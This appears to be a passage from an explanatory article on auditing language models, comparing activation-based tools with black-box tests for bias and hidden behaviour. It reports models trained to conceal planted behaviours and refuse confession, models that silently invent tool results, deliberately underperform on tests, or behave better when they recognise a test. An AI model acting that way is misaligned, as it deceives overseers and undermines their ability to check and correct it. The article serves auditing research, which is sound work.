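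| Model | Outside, dialect | Outside, stated race | Inside, dialect vector | Inside, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B (legal model) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues stress that the two inside measurements always agree on the direction of the bias and are usually similar in size, while the outside results vary widely with the wording. That agreement shows that the method is consistent, but not that the score predicts how a model will treat anyone. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted White defendants more often, by 6 to 15 points. An auditor who looked only at the inside scores would have expected the opposite.

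Saul's score also fell from about 20 to 5 when the researchers changed the vector. They think this is because the two vectors came from different layers of the model and had different scales. If an auditor had set the limit at 10, the model would have failed with one vector and passed with the other.

Also, real applications may never contain as strong a signal as the auditor adds. The researchers set the range of *λ* using texts chosen to express gender or race, and they acknowledge that such texts may not represent what a deployed model receives. The slope could therefore reveal a dependence that few real applicants would trigger.

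Cyberey and colleagues tested this on the loan task by replacing the stated gender with first names, using US birth records to measure how often parents give each name to girls. With the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap between men and women was 4.26 points, close to the inside score of 5.11, so the dependence was real and ordinary text could trigger it. But when they also included slightly less gendered names, the gap fell to 1.26 points. For most names, the original outside test was more accurate than the inside score.

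The name test also corrected a misleading result for a finance model. Changing the stated gender had suggested a bias against women, but the steering audit and the name test both suggested a bias against men.

The name test is a black-box test, so better inputs were enough to expose the bias from outside. The steering audit was useful because it showed there was a bias to look for. An automated search for hidden factors, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues built, might also have found it.

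A second check asked whether steering gender also disturbed the model's use of other information. For each input, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in the model's scores that the input explains on its own:

Share explained = variance of the average score across values of the input ÷ total variance of the scores

Credit history explained 33% of the variation in Llama's scores before steering and 34% during it. In each of four models, steering changed the share explained by any of the five most important inputs by at most one percentage point, while adding names to the text changed it by up to seven. On this task, then, steering isolated gender better than editing the text did.

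The method still assumes that a concept lies along a single direction, which is not true of every concept. It also doesn't identify which words in an application trigger the bias, so an employer would learn that its model depends on gender but not which phrases to remove.

### Tools that describe activations in words

A steering audit works only for concepts the auditor has already named. Some newer tools try to describe in plain language whatever a model's activations contain.

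In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. They tested these "oracles" on models that concealed information. One group had learned to give clues to a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for looking inside the model. It identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier inside tool. The oracle matched or beat the best outside method on two of three such tests.

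Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses wrong and tends to answer even when it has little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may also succeed by working out the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. In that case the oracle adds nothing, because an outsider could read the text.

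Anthropic has used a different tool when checking its own models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more closely the second copy succeeds, the more information the description must contain:

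Reconstruction score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The researchers reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true, and some contain false details, such as a named king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, so the researchers look for claims that recur and confirm them by other means.

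For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers into English. An outsider could have noticed the Russian replies but not traced them to the training data.

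Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tool on tasks closer to an audit, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. In some tasks, the model's lookup tool was broken, and the model invented a result without saying so. Descriptions of the invented passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake.

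The model also identified a writer's native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the writer's essay, so its activations held information that was missing from its direct answers. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the essay. A capable outside reader may therefore have less need for a weaker model's activations.

The tool was less useful for working out why a model gave a particular answer. When the researchers gave the model misleading hints, their improvements to the tool did not make its descriptions any better at showing which wrong answers the hints had caused. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor can answer this kind of question directly with a paired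 test, for example by checking whether an applicant would have got an interview under another name.

Describing every activation in a long transcript also takes too much computation. Averaging the activations over longer passages reduces the number of descriptions, but it can weaken a signal that appears at only one point.

### A contest between inside and outside tools

The broadest comparison is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could chat with each model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

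The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool, which worked entirely from outside the model, raised that to 58.0%. A helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the model under audit continued them without the usual chat format. Without that format, its output was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the auditor slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession. The outside tools also hardly helped with the most difficult models.

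Whether inside tools help an auditor depends on the behaviour planted in the model. In one set of tests, chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. An activation oracle, which is an inside tool, raised that to 14, and the best outside tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No inside tool helped expose this behaviour, but an outside tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 of 16 attempts. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test.

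Part of the problem was how the auditor used its tools. Some inside tools returned relevant evidence, but the auditor still didn't guess correctly, and one kind of steering made models report faults they didn't have. A better auditor might get more from the same tools. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, so they may be easier or harder to find than a bias that a model picks up from ordinary text. *AuditBench* did not include Anthropic's newer tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it helped auditing agents find the cause of misbehaviour in a deliberately misaligned model, but they tested only one such model.

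### How much access auditors should have

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions. With access to the model's weights and activations, they can search for failures more thoroughly, study how the model works and retrain it to test what it can do. The paper also argues that auditors should see how the company built and deployed the system, including its code, data, documentation and internal test results.

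The Russian replies support both requests, since the activations suggested a cause and the training data confirmed it. Outside tests can also fail completely, as in an experiment cited by Sheshadri and colleagues where black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Behavioural evidence is weaker when a model can recognise a test, because it may then behave better than it would with real applicants or patients. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude's activations that it recognised tests without saying so. These signs became less common when they made the tests more realistic, but they could not check directly what the model believed.

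*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for a more modest requirement, that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the results come from the system itself and an auditor can easily ask it the same question thousands of times. Wider access could expose trade secrets or help someone find weaknesses to exploit. These risks are a good reason to control who sees a model's weights, but a weaker reason to refuse paired tests, which reveal only how the system responds.

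The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, since a minimum can still be insufficient for some audits. Cost and reliability matter more in choosing between them. Training an activation oracle took about 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-weight model, and about 90 hours for a 70-billion-weight model, so computing power is not always the obstacle. An auditor also needs the weights, people who can interpret the results and a way to confirm them. A false finding of bias from an inside tool could lead a company to spend months fixing a problem that never affected anyone.

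In hiring, documents that show the cut-off score and the vendor's instructions may often be more useful to an auditor than the model's activations. Outside researchers usually lack even black-box access.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and what methods they used. For the model in the loan experiment, one report could accurately give a gender gap of 0.69 points and another a bias score of 5.11. Without this disclosure, a bank that saw only one of these numbers would not know which test had produced it.
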